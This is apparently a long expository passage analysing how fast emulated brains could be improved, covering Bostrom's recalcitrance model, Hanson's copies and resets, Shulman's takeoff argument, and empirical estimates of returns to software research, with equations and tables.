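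In practice, the change is gradual. After a few tweaks, the original brain is still the best guide to what the altered one will do. Someone who knew the accountant could predict how the emulation would react to a difficult client. If engineers enlarge the cortex, replace the cerebellum with a program and rewrite the learning rule, the original becomes a poor guide, and the evidence that the emulation was sane and trustworthy no longer applies to the new system. Its makers then have to predict its behavior from its design and from tests, as they would for any other AI.

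Engineers might also reach this point by removing traits. A commenter in Hanson's *Can Human-Like Software Win?* imagines a helpline worker without the normal concern about insults, and a programmer without sexual feelings or desire for glory. Each cut would save computing power. But removing the concern about insults without harming the worker's understanding of angry customers would already require knowing a good deal about designing minds.

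That knowledge might be more useful for building a new system than for improving the old one. If researchers found the rule by which the cortex learns, they could try to insert an improved version into an adult emulation, where billions of synapses have adjusted to the old rule. Or they could use it in an untrained artificial network, which has no person's memories to protect. Chalmers expects something similar, that emulation may not be extendible but would help people find a method that is.

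The knowledge needed to improve an emulated brain could arrive well before the first emulation. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014), Bostrom thought that work on emulation would probably lead to brain-inspired AI before it produced even a distorted, roughly human mind. *The Age of Em* assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human-level ability when emulations arrive. That assumption no longer looks safe, and if it is wrong, a project seeking a more capable mind may have little reason to start with an emulation.

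Hanson doesn't think human-like software is bound to lose to other software. Once both run on the same hardware, human-like software has to compete on quality, and it has the advantage of fitting the languages, firms and laws people have already built. He thinks people expect it to lose mainly because they expect someone to invent entirely new kinds of software. Those could include distant descendants of emulations, changed so much that it would be hard to say whether they were still human-like software or a new kind.

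Growth can move from one method to another, which matters for forecasting. *Superintelligence 6* summarises Bostrom's argument that recalcitrance can drop abruptly when a system that is easier to improve overtakes one that is harder to improve. Suppose altered emulations have stopped improving at a score of 100, while a designed AI scores 60 and doubles its score every year. The best score stays at 100 for about nine months, until the designed AI overtakes the emulations, and then doubles every year. Someone who had measured only the emulations would have expected the plateau to continue.

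## Choosing, copying, training and managing emulations

An employer who wants a better emulated accountant could scan a more talented accountant, give a copy of the current one more training, or organise the copies so that they spend fewer of their paid hours asleep. These methods leave the brain model unchanged and require no theory of how brains work. They draw on people's long experience of hiring, teaching and managing one another.

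### Scanning more people

Suppose talent for a job follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and a project scans *n* people at random and copies only the best. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, estimate how many standard deviations above average the best person will be:

$$\text{best of } n \approx \left(0.2069\,\ln(\ln n) + 0.942\right)^4$$

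| People scanned | Best person (standard deviations above average) | Same position on an IQ scale | Extra scans per extra standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 123 | 6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 138 | 94 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 149 | 1,200 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 158 | 15,000 |

The last column compares each row with the one above it, starting from one random person. Each tenfold increase in scanning adds less talent than the last, so the number of extra scans needed per unit of talent gained rises more than tenfold at every step. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* puts the best of ten billion people at only about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean.

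A single human connectome might cost $24 billion, so a project would test volunteers while they were alive and scan the best one, rather than scan 1,000 people at random. Testing is cheap but imperfect. If test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with ability at the job, the top scorer out of 10,000 will on average be only about 1.9 standard deviations above average in ability, half as far as in score. A long public record of excellent work is probably a better guide than a test.

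The gains from choosing whom to scan could therefore be over before the first emulation runs. If the first template came from a Nobel laureate, later scans could add little in that laureate's field. Hanson expects the first scans to be of people at the peak of their careers, but he also expects those scans to destroy the brain, which should put off a lot of healthy, successful people. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) suggested that many of the first emulations might be cryonics patients (people frozen after death in the hope of later revival), if it were easier to get legal permission to experiment on their brains. These patients would not have been chosen for their professional skill, so the next template could be a large improvement.

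Standard deviations can also be a misleading measure of what an employer gains. If output doubles with each standard deviation, the best of 10 people produces 2.9 times as much as an average person, the best of 100 produces 5.7 times as much, and the best of 10,000 about 14 times. Each tenfold increase in the number of people scanned then adds more output than the previous one, although the gain per scan still falls.

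### Whether one brain would be enough

Bostrom suggests that a few scans, possibly just one, could capture most of the economic gains, because copies of the same person can train in different fields. A company could scan one quick learner and train the copies as tax lawyers and chip designers. *Replication Ethics* (2017) points out that copying one person also means the work of making the emulation more efficient has to be done only once, however many copies there are.

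The best person in one field is rarely the best in another. If a customer can hire a copy of the best tax lawyer for the same price as a copy of a talented all-rounder, the all-rounder won't get much tax work. Hanson expects copies of about 1,000 people, rather than copies of a single person, to earn most of the wages.

Copies of one person also tend to make the same mistakes. Hanson noted in 1994 that their reduced diversity of thought could put them at a disadvantage in creative work. The same problem affects forecasting. If *n* forecasters each have a typical error of *σ*, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, then the typical error of their average is

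$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *ρ* is 0.8 for copies of one person and 0.3 for different people. Averaging the forecasts of a thousand copies then reduces the error by 11%, while averaging those of ten different people reduces it by 39%. The pattern holds whenever copies agree with one another more than different people do. For work that depends on independent judgement, adding a second template could help more than adding another thousand copies of the first.

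### Training one copy for everyone

A project has to train an emulation only once and can then copy the trained version. At five times human speed, which is roughly the limit on present chips, ten years of study would take two years and cost about $700 million in computing. Spread over 1,000 copies, that is $700,000 each.

Faster emulations would finish training sooner, but only if their teachers and equipment kept up. Hanson expected fast emulations to master book-learning quickly, but thought people learn most jobs mainly by watching and working with colleagues, who at first would be ordinary humans. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* similarly argues that practical experience, including setbacks, teaches people more than reading does. The last column below assumes half of the learning must happen at normal human speed.

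| Speed compared with a person | Ten years of study | If half is tied to human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years |
| 5 | 2 years | 6 years |
| 50 | 10 weeks | 5.1 years |
| 1,000 | 3.7 days | 5 years |

Amdahl's law also applies here, because slow colleagues limit the overall speedup just as slow code does in a program. The limit would loosen as more colleagues became emulations, but an emulation learning to farm would still have to wait for crops to grow.

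Running an emulation faster also doesn't change how much it learns per subjective year. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) reviewed almost a century of measurements and concluded that people take in and act on only about 10 bits of information per second, although their senses collect about a billion. A fast typist produces 10 bits per second, because English text carries only about one bit per letter. Record holders in memory contests take in about 5 bits per second when memorising binary digits and 18 when memorising a pack of cards.

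At 10 bits per second and 16 waking hours a day, ten years of study comes to at most about 260 megabytes. Scientific American reports Zheng and Meister's calculation that a lifetime's learning would fit on a small thumb drive. The measurements of this rate come from tasks with a correct answer, such as typing, so they may miss some of what an apprentice learns of a craft. But an accurate emulation would inherit the limit, and adding memory chips wouldn't raise it. Zheng and Meister consider its cause unexplained, so nobody yet knows what a redesign would have to change.

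Hanson expects emulations to become inflexible with age, which would also limit training. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, he said an emulation's useful career would last perhaps one subjective century. At 1,000 times human speed, a century would pass in about five weeks. The owner could go back to a younger saved copy, but it wouldn't know anything the older one had learned since the save.

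One emulation with a hundred useful years could therefore master perhaps ten fields, at ten years each. A hundred copies could master a hundred fields between them, and a project could add as many more specialists as it could afford to run. But the copies would still have to explain things to one another, because combining their memories in one emulation would require redesigning the brain.

### Finding better ways to teach

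Teaching methods could keep improving for longer. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) proposes teaching thousands or millions of copies in different ways, testing them, and using the best performers as the template for the next generation.

Such experiments would be much more precise than ordinary ones. *The Impact of Running People on Computers* (2013) points out that the same person could be in both the experimental group and the control group. Suppose a new method raises exam scores by 2 points. If different people's scores vary by 15 points, each group would need 900 students by the rule of thumb from the fidelity tests. If scores vary by only 5 points between copies of one person, 100 would be enough. The method might suit only that person, but this hardly matters to an employer whose staff are all copies of that person.

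Picking the best graduate has diminishing returns, just as picking the best person to scan does. The best of 1,000 trained copies should be about 3.2 standard deviations above their average, but copies of one person probably differ much less than strangers do, and some of the difference will be luck. If their real ability has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best copy is only 6 or 7 points above the average. This explains why Hanson expects employers to want very consistent workers but very varied trainees, since an employer can copy the one trainee who turns out brilliantly and ignore the rest.

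A project that always continued from the last winner would also end up with an ageing template. It could avoid this by keeping the winning teaching method and using it on a young copy. Each round would then start with a better teaching method and a brain that could still learn. This would keep working until the remaining improvements were too small to detect or the student was already learning as fast as a human brain can.

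### Copying, resetting, pausing and changing speed

In most jobs, an emulation's owner pays for many hours when the emulation isn't working. An emulated accountant who works 8 hours a day still has to run for the other 16, because the brain needs sleep and leisure to stay well. If the owner instead saves the accountant's state after a good night's sleep, starts a copy for each task and ends that copy when the task is done, nearly all the computing time goes into work. The owner gets three times as much work for the same money, or twice as much if the accountant was already working 12 hours a day. Hanson, who calls these short-lived copies "spurs", also estimates a saving of a factor of two or three.

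Mental fatigue also lowers performance, by about 0.1% a minute or 6% after an hour, according to a figure from Hanson quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). Most of the saving therefore seems to come from skipping sleep and leisure. Shulman is more optimistic about copying workers at their best, because distraction and boredom also make performance vary. He suggests that copies of a worker's peak state might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.

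Hanson's talk *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?* describes a plumber who remembers 20 years of working only two hours a day. Each day the plumber split into a thousand copies, each of whom did a two-hour job, and only one went on to the next day. The surviving plumber remembers a life of leisure, even though about 99% of the hours that somebody paid for were work.

The disadvantage is that whatever the other 999 copies learned is lost. Slate Star Codex describes a surgeon who operates until tired and is then replaced by the same well-rested copy, forever. This surgeon would never work tired but would never improve either. Shulman has a partial solution for longer projects: let one copy study the background, save it, and use that informed version for all the short tasks that follow.

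Resetting can also improve the thinking itself. A person who isn't sure whether an assumption is true finds it hard to reason wholeheartedly from either answer. *The Impact of Running People on Computers* suggests assuring some copies that it is true and others that it is false, then comparing what they come up with. (This involves lying to half of them, which might make the emulation suspicious of future assurances if it ever found out.)

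Pausing is useful for skills that are rarely needed. An expert on an unusual disease could spend years in storage and wake when a patient arrived, having forgotten nothing, although some of that knowledge might be out of date. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save themselves every five subjective minutes. At 3.5 petabytes per copy, full saves at that rate would fill about an exabyte per subjective day, so emulations would probably have to save only the synapses that had changed.

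Running an emulation faster mostly saves calendar time. At 1,000 times the speed, an emulation could take a week's holiday in ten minutes, but if cost rises in line with speed, the holiday costs as much as before. Hanson expects managers to run faster than their staff. A manager at eight times the staff's speed has eight hours of attention for each hour the staff work. That manager costs about as much to run as eight managers at the staff's speed, but the firm can get consistent decisions from one manager instead of needing eight to agree.

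Shulman describes the benefit of using peak-state copies as a "one-time flat multiplier". Once a firm has made every paid hour productive, it can't repeat that gain. Managers would still have other new practices to discover, because nobody has ever had staff they could copy and reset. But eventually they would be left with the ordinary problems of running an organisation. Humanity already puts vast effort into those problems, and Bostrom estimates that this effort increases humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of percent a year.

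### Coordination costs

Suppose the accountant sends out a thousand copies in the morning and each writes a 500-word report. At 250 words a minute, reading all the reports would take 33 hours. Other copies could summarise them, but each layer of summaries loses detail and adds delay. Direct conversation scales even worse, since ten copies can form 45 pairs and a thousand can form almost 500,000. However, copies start with the same habits and vocabulary, which should make them unusually easy to work with until their experiences diverge.

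Members of very fast teams also have to stay close together. According to Hanson, emulations running at 1,000 times human speed must be within 15 kilometres of one another to meet comfortably in virtual reality. At that speed, a human reaction time of about a tenth of a second shrinks to a ten-thousandth of a second, which is long enough for light to travel 15 kilometres and back. At a million times human speed the limit would be 15 metres, which leaves little room for the computers.

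Trust could be easier within a group of copies. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if its members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. Such a group could exhaustively test the loyalties of one saved copy, staff a whole organisation with copies of it, and replace each worker before experience changed its values. Members would neither object to being deleted nor sell the group's secrets.

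But a worker whose values never drift also never learns very much, so the group has to choose how much learning to give up for stable values. If the tests missed a flaw in the saved copy, every member has it. Large groups could also cause problems for everyone else. Hanson expects shifting coalitions of copies to dominate the politics of firms and cities, with high costs from lobbying and repeated changes of policy.

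### How rules could raise or lower recalcitrance

Bostrom also describes a political source of recalcitrance. Emulations, or humans who sympathise with them, could campaign for limits on copying, bans on certain experiments, and a minimum wage. Such laws would directly reduce many of the gains above. For example, employers would lose the saving from spurs if every copy had a right to go on living, and a consent requirement could stop most of the mass experiments on teaching.

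Some of these laws would reduce optimisation power rather than raise recalcitrance. A ban on experiments raises recalcitrance because researchers need more effort to find each improvement. A limit on copies mainly reduces optimisation power because fewer emulated researchers can make that effort. Both slow progress, but relaxing the limit on copies would help little if the remaining problems were too hard for extra researchers to solve.

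Competition could have the opposite effect. Bostrom thinks that early restraint might give way to unrestricted exploitation as its economic and strategic disadvantages became clear. Shulman argues that if emulations let an economy double every few weeks, countries that restricted them would soon be under enormous pressure. An economy that doubled every month would overtake one 100 times its size within seven months if the larger one did not grow. The same pressure would favour altering emulations to make them more productive, even at some risk of insanity or changed values. All this depends on very fast growth, however, and a country falling behind by 2% a year might well keep its restrictions.

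Governments could also agree on limits. Hanson warns that a global limit on copying would need strong surveillance, which would be hard to manage. Surveillance should be easiest at the start, when an emulation needs tens of thousands of chips and is difficult to hide, and harder once one fits in an office. Shulman suggests that emulations could do the inspecting. Rival countries would form joint teams of trusted copies and regularly reset them, so that inspectors couldn't pass on the secrets they had seen. Emulation might therefore make treaties easier to enforce, though it also makes cheating profitable.

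Some laws would make improvement easier. Hanson expects most emulations to fear the theft of their minds, which could lead to slavery or torture. Good protection against theft might persuade more talented people to be scanned. Shulman notes that whoever pays for expensive training experiments needs a way to stop others from copying the trained emulations for free, and patents or copyright could help.

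Rules for emulations may matter less if other AI is already doing the work. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a report on expert forecasts, concludes that emulations, if anyone ever creates them, will probably arrive in the distant future or after AI that matches humans in every area. An employer facing a minimum wage for emulations could switch to an AI system that the law didn't cover. The law would slow the improvement of emulations but might not slow the improvement of machine intelligence as a whole.

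A plateau caused by law can look the same from outside as one caused by a shortage of good ideas, but it can end much faster. Suppose a law forbids resetting, which would otherwise cut the cost of emulated work by two-thirds. If the government repeals the law, employers can get the whole saving almost immediately, without new research. Employers who already reset their workers can't get this saving again from a change in the law.

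The unused gains can also grow while the law is in force, as a hardware overhang does, and researchers in other countries may develop methods that local firms can't yet use. Hanson argued in 1994 that people shouldn't try to delay emulation for political reasons, because delay would make the eventual transition more sudden. His prediction seems right if the supporting technology keeps improving, but his conclusion doesn't follow, because a few extra years could be worth a more sudden transition if people used them to agree on how to treat emulations and whom to scan.

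## How rising recalcitrance changes the speed of growth

Every kind of improvement described so far eventually gets harder. Growth doesn't have to slow down as a result, because each saving also lets a project run more emulated researchers to look for the next one. Whether it slows depends on whether the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

Bostrom's relation, *dI/dt = O/R*, predicts nothing until someone chooses formulas for optimisation power and recalcitrance. Let *I* be the number of emulated researchers that a fixed stock of computers can run, as a multiple of the number at the start. Suppose these researchers do all the work, and the work gets harder as a power of *I*:

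$$O = I, \qquad R = kI^a, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{I^{1-a}}{k}$$

Here *k* sets the time scale and *a* sets how quickly recalcitrance rises. Starting from *I* = 1, the solution is

$$I(t) = \left(1 + \frac{at}{k}\right)^{1/a}$$

or the exponential *e* to the power *t/k* if *a* is zero. The table takes *k* as 12 months.

| *a* | Time to double | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow a thousandfold | Long-run growth |
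|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 7 months | 16 months | 23 months | Infinite after 24 months |
| 0 | 8 months | 28 months | 7 years | Exponential |
| 0.5 | 10 months | 4 years | 61 years | As *t*² |
| 1 | 12 months | 9 years | 999 years | A straight line |
| 2 | 18 months | 50 years | 500,000 years | As the square root of *t* |

Each doubling takes 2ᵃ times as long as the one before. The first doubling takes between 7 and 18 months in every row, so an observer who saw only that doubling would have trouble telling whether growth would run away or nearly stop.

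When *a* is between 0 and 1, the number of emulated researchers added each month rises, but each doubling takes longer than the last, so people looking at the same growth can disagree about whether it is speeding up. At *a* = 0.5, for example, the number of researchers first grows by 8.3% a month, and by only 0.83% a month once it has grown a hundredfold. The monthly increase is by then ten times as large, because 0.83% of 100 is ten times as much as 8.3% of 1.

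When *a* is between −1 and 0, each doubling takes more research than the last but less time. At *a* = −0.5, for example, each doubling takes 41% more research, but twice as many researchers are doing it, so it takes 29% less time. Evidence that each doubling needs more research than the last therefore isn't enough to rule out a runaway.

The infinite growth in the top row comes partly from the formula. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that when the growth rate is a power of *I*, there is nothing between exponential growth and growth that becomes infinite on a particular date. If the growth rate were *I* log *I*, *I* would grow faster than any exponential but stay finite forever. Ord also doubts that anyone who works with these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. The models could still describe a large part of the growth before some limit takes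 effect.

### Crossover and Bostrom's 18 months

Emulations can't do all the research at first. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point where a system starts to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else does. A box in *Superintelligence* describes what might happen at that point.

Bostrom assumes that outsiders supply a constant effort *c* and that the system's capacity doubles every 18 months before its own contribution matters. Constant effort produces steady doubling only if recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, which is the case *a* = −1. Adding the system's own effort gives

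$$\frac{dI}{dt} = (c + I)\,I, \qquad c = \frac{\ln 2}{18} \text{ per month}$$

Crossover comes when *I* equals *c*. Integrating from there, the time to grow *N*-fold is

$$t = \frac{18}{\ln 2}\,\ln\left(\frac{2N}{N+1}\right) \text{ months}$$

For *N* = 2 this is 7.5 months, and as *N* increases without limit it approaches 18 months. The system reaches thousandfold growth less than a day before the 18-month limit.

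This result depends heavily on recalcitrance continuing to fall. If it stopped falling at crossover and stayed constant, the next doubling would take 10.5 months, only three months longer, and growing a thousandfold would take 13.5 years.

Bostrom bases the falling recalcitrance on past progress in computing and treats the effort behind that progress as roughly constant, but it wasn't. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Bloom and colleagues, which found that industries from agriculture to semiconductors needed ever more research to keep growing at a steady rate. In the notation used here, *a* was above −1. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues more broadly that Bostrom and Chalmers both rest their case on growth assumptions they don't adequately support. Bostrom does present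 the box as an illustration and says other trajectories are possible.

It is also unclear how soon a project would reach crossover. Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 6* uses Google as an example. Suppose Google made its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching. They would save 0.05% of their time, so Google would make its next improvement only 0.05% faster.

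An emulated engineer would contribute far more than that because it could do the engineer's whole job, but it has to be affordable. At five times human speed, even the leanest emulation in the 2026 estimate costs $4,000 per hour of thought, 20 times as much as a senior professional. To match the professional's cost on the same chips, it would have to run at 100 times human speed. The record for simulating even a square millimetre of cortex is 22.7 times real time. Cheaper chips or simpler models would also reduce the cost.

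Humans, or other kinds of AI, would therefore have to find many of the early savings themselves. If the first emulation costs $8,000 per hour of thought, they have to make it 40 times cheaper before hiring it makes financial sense. Suppose Hanson's "several orders of magnitude" of easy gains means a thousandfold. By the time emulated researchers take over, only a 25-fold gain is left. (A government might pay for emulated researchers sooner, but it would get few of them for its money.)

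### When the improvements run out

In the power-law model, improvements get harder to find but never run out. But some gains available to an emulation would run out. For example, once each neuron is modeled as a single point, there are no compartments left to merge. Cunningham and colleagues give a similar example from AI. If the low-level code that runs on a chip is already 50% efficient, programmers can at most double its speed.

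To model a finite stock of gains, let *M* be the highest level that *I* can reach, and let recalcitrance rise without limit as *I* approaches it:

$$R = \frac{k}{1 - I/M}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{I}{k}\left(1 - \frac{I}{M}\right)$$

The solution is the logistic curve, an S-shape that ecologists use for a population filling its habitat:

$$I(t) = \frac{M}{1 + (M-1)e^{-t/k}}$$

With *k* at 12 months and *M* at 1,000, it compares with endless exponential growth as follows.

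| Level reached | Months, endless gains | Months, finite gains |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28 | 28 |
| 100 | 55 | 57 |
| 500 | 75 | 83 |
| 900 | 82 | 109 |
| 990 | 83 | 138 |

The slowdown comes late. At level 100, the project has made two-thirds of its doublings and is only about a month behind the exponential curve. Recalcitrance has risen by 11%, which would be hard to notice in a record of research spending. At level 500 recalcitrance has doubled, and at 990 it is 100 times what it would be if gains were endless. So even several years of steady exponential growth would be weak evidence of how much room for improvement remained.

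If people have already made the first 40-fold saving, emulated researchers start with *M* at 25. They get halfway to the ceiling after 38 months and 99% of the way after 93 months. With endless gains, they would reach the same levels after 30 and 39 months. Shulman and Hanson could then both be partly right, since the emulated researchers would set off a burst of growth that would soon fade.

Cunningham and colleagues describe another way for a "growth spurt" to end. Suppose an emulation initially uses half its resources to simulate neurons and half to simulate synapses, and researchers can reduce only the neuron half. The total can then never fall by more than half, however quickly they improve the neuron simulation. Growth could pick up again if someone found a way to simulate synapses with fewer resources. The full growth curve might then be a series of S-shapes separated by plateaus of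 unknown length.

AI software may have much more room to improve. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes AI could become between a million and 10¹⁶ times more efficient after automating AI research. With the number of chips held constant, its model gives about a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress happening in one year, and about a 20% chance of ten years of progress in that time. An emulation should have less room to improve because its owner has to preserve a particular brain, while an AI developer can discard an old design.

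### Shulman's reply to Hanson

Hanson had expected further savings to become hard to find soon after the first easy ones. Shulman replied in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* that the number of researchers would jump at about the same time. Once an emulated engineer costs less than a human one, the project can copy an engineer who already knows its system instead of recruiting and training outsiders. If a few thousand people of mixed ability were still progressing well, a much larger workforce copied from the best of them should make more progress, even with diminishing returns.

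Shulman describes this with three quantities. The stock of knowledge *s* is the number of researcher-years spent on the design so far, *h* is the project's hardware, and *e* is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Then

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = h \cdot e(s)$$

Suppose the amount of knowledge gained per year doubles *r* times whenever total knowledge doubles. If *r* is 1, knowledge grows exponentially. If *r* is larger, each doubling of knowledge takes less time than the last, and if it is smaller, each takes more.

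With *h* fixed, ten times the hardware makes everything happen ten times as fast, but whether growth slows or accelerates depends only on the shape of *e(s)*. Shulman therefore goes too far in saying that steady doubling would need a very specific *e(s)* for each amount of hardware, and that ten times as much hardware would cause an immediate explosion. Shulman's statement makes sense for a project aiming for a particular doubling time, and a decade of progress in a year might look like an explosion to outsiders anyway.

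Suppose 4,000 people work for ten years, a total of 40,000 researcher-years, to make emulations as cheap as human workers. A tenth of the world's current chips could then run about 40,000 emulated researchers, who would do the same amount of work in one year even if they never got cheaper to run.

| | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling of total research | 8.9 months | 7.6 months |
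| Tenth doubling | 31 months | 1.6 months |
| All ten doublings | 15 years | 3.3 years |

The early jump that Shulman predicts happens in both columns. Whichever value of *r* is right, the project does ten years' worth of research in under nine months. The results in the two columns differ after that, but not because of the size of the workforce on the first day.

Hanson objected in the comments that selling emulations makes a project rich, but anyone else with money can also pay for research, and a project that uses an emulation as a researcher gives up the income from renting it out. Shulman answered that the only owner of an affordable design could turn money into research much more cheaply than rivals who still had to hire people. This argument is mostly about which project gets ahead, since the total effort going into better emulations could rise just as much if the leading project rented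 its emulations to everyone.

### What extra researchers can't speed up

Researchers often duplicate one another's work. If doubling their number less than doubles progress, optimisation power grows more slowly than *I*. If it grows only as the square root of *I*, for example, then even with constant recalcitrance *I* grows as *t*² instead of exponentially. Duplication could be especially bad among copies of one engineer, who would tend to have the same ideas.

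More money doesn't reliably buy faster progress either. Grace compared funding for renewable energy, which jumped after the 1979 oil crisis, with several measures of how the technology improved. She found surprisingly little relationship between them, and some of the progress curves were almost straight. Those measures could have lagged years behind the research, so this is only weak evidence against Shulman's argument, which depends on a strong link between effort and results.

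Testing could become a much larger burden as the remaining gains get smaller. Suppose the typical new improvement becomes half as large whenever efficiency doubles. The next doubling then needs about twice as many improvements, and each takes four times as many test runs to detect, so the testing for each doubling rises eightfold. In the rate relation, *a* would be 2, and each doubling would take four times as long as the last.

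Tests also use chips that could otherwise run researchers. This could be a serious problem for AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues cite evidence that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they say it is unclear whether experiments do need to. Emulation has an advantage because any reduction in the compute needed to run an emulation also reduces the compute needed to test it.

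Some delays remain no matter how many chips the project has. Ord calls the time for one pass through the feedback loop the generation time, and shows that growth can't become infinite in finite time unless the generation time falls rapidly towards zero. Suppose each doubling in Bostrom's box had to pass a test that takes ten weeks, as a year-long fidelity test would at five times human speed. The first three doublings already take longer than that, so the test doesn't slow growth for the first 15 months. After that, every doubling takes ten weeks, so growth is only exponential, and the system takes 31 months to grow a thousandfold instead of 18.

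Faster emulations would shorten this test, but they wouldn't speed up work on living tissue. Emulated neuroscientists who needed a new recording from a growing animal would have to wait for the animal to grow. According to *Superintelligence 6*, the writer Kevin Kelly makes a similar criticism of fast takeoffs in general. He argues that speeding up thought won't speed up progress much, because slower processes soon hold it back.

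Some improvements to an emulated brain take much longer to test than others. Programmers can check within minutes that tidier code gives the same output, so a huge workforce could use up those gains very quickly. A new learning rule, however, might need subjective years of testing. With more researchers, the quick improvements would therefore run out sooner, leaving only the slow work.

### Benthall's case for high recalcitrance

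Benthall offers an argument that recalcitrance would prevent an explosion altogether. It begins with a model in which both optimisation power and recalcitrance rise in a straight line with intelligence:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\alpha_o I + \beta_o}{\alpha_r I + \beta_r}$$

Once *I* is large, the constants β hardly matter and the growth rate approaches α*ₒ*/α*ᵣ*. Intelligence then grows linearly, as it does when *a* = 1. Benthall contrasts this with the exponential growth that comes from constant recalcitrance, but does not discuss the cases in between. If recalcitrance rises more slowly than intelligence, growth still speeds up in absolute terms.

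To show that recalcitrance really would be high, Benthall looks at prediction, which any intelligent planner has to be good at. The model is an ideal reasoner who starts with some beliefs and updates them by Bayes' rule as data comes in. There are four ways for this reasoner to predict better:

- **Accuracy.** It can calculate the update more precisely, but not better than perfectly.
- **Speed.** It can use faster methods, up to the limit of its hardware.
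- **Starting beliefs.** Better ones would help, but it has no intelligent way to choose them without data.
- **Data.** It can learn from better data, but has to get them from the world outside.

Benthall concludes that a system can't improve its predictions very much just by modifying itself.

Recalcitrance does become infinite at these limits, but the limits may be far away. In the finite-stock model, for example, the project can improve a thousandfold before recalcitrance becomes infinite. Human reasoning is presumably far from perfect, and the first emulation could be far from using its chips as efficiently as possible.

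An emulation project also wouldn't be a closed system. It could rent more computers, run experiments, or scan somebody else who started out with different beliefs. (People disagree about enough things that this should be easy to arrange.)

The argument that a lack of data would slow progress is the most persuasive. Without new measurements, a thousand emulated neuroscientists would eventually be going over the same old ones. But much of the data needed to make emulations cheaper could come from running emulations and recording what every cell does. A lack of data would do more to limit research on how to build a better mind, since nobody has one to record.

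### Measured returns to research

Other fields offer some evidence about *a*. Adding up all the research needed to reach level *I* gives

$$C = \int R\,dI \propto I^{1+a}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad I \propto C^{1/(1+a)}$$

Economists call the exponent the returns to research, *r* = 1/(1 + *a*). Each time cumulative research doubles, output doubles *r* times, as in Shulman's equation. If *r* is above 1, *a* is negative, and growth accelerates when researchers feed their gains back into research. When growth is steady, dividing the growth rate of output by the growth rate of research effort gives an estimate of *r*.

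Bloom and colleagues' finding that steady growth takes ever more effort puts *a* above −1. It doesn't determine the sign of *a*, so people who cite it as proof against an explosion are claiming too much. Studies of software give narrower estimates. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) covers five areas of software, including SAT solvers, which solve logic puzzles, and linear programming solvers, which find the best plan under a set of constraints. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI might automate the economy, summarises the same research with a value of about 1.25. Chan and colleagues report Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates the returns to making AI researchers cheaper to run.

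| Field | *r* | *a* |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.825 | 0.21 |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 | 0.22 to −0.59 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.18 to −0.73 |
| SAT solvers | 1.28 to 6.90 | −0.22 to −0.86 |
| Linear programming | 0.25 to 3.10 | 3.08 to −0.68 |
| Software in general (*GATE*) | About 1.25 | −0.20 |
| Three areas of AI (central estimates) | 1.2 to 1.9 | −0.17 to −0.47 |
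| Efficiency of AI researchers (Tadepalli) | 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) | −0.07 (1.22 to −0.60) |

The ranges for vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming are 90% intervals, and Tadepalli's is a 95% interval. Most include values both above and below 1. The central estimates tend to suggest acceleration, but the one for chess, which has the best data, suggests deceleration. Even for chess, *Estimating Idea Production* describes the evidence that research effort drove progress as weak. It also warns that dividing one growth rate by the other probably overstates the returns for chess by a lot.

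Chess engines, SAT solvers and linear programming are perhaps the closest comparisons for emulation code, since they have fixed rules or a correct answer that programmers can't change. But programmers can still invent new ways to search for a chess move. They don't have that freedom with emulation code, so the returns from improving it could be lower than for any of these.

Chan and colleagues show how much acceleration such estimates could produce. They write AI progress as

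$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

where *A* is the quality of the software, *λ* is how strongly progress responds to extra researchers and *β* is how quickly ideas get harder to find. The returns *r* are *λ/β*. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's results gives *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last, and with a first doubling of 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster in about 17 months.

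A *λ* of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress. Ord and Tadepalli both assume that *λ* is at most 1, because researchers get in one another's way. *GATE* treats the ratio *λ/β* as more reliable than either number alone. With the same ratio and a *λ* of 1, growth is still very fast: each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

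However, Chan and colleagues list reasons why the estimates of *r* could be too high. The data come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the gains credited to research may have depended on bigger computers. The estimates could also be too low, since most of them leave out improvements made after a model's main training. Whatever *r* is now, it has to fall below 1 eventually, because software can't improve past its physical limits.

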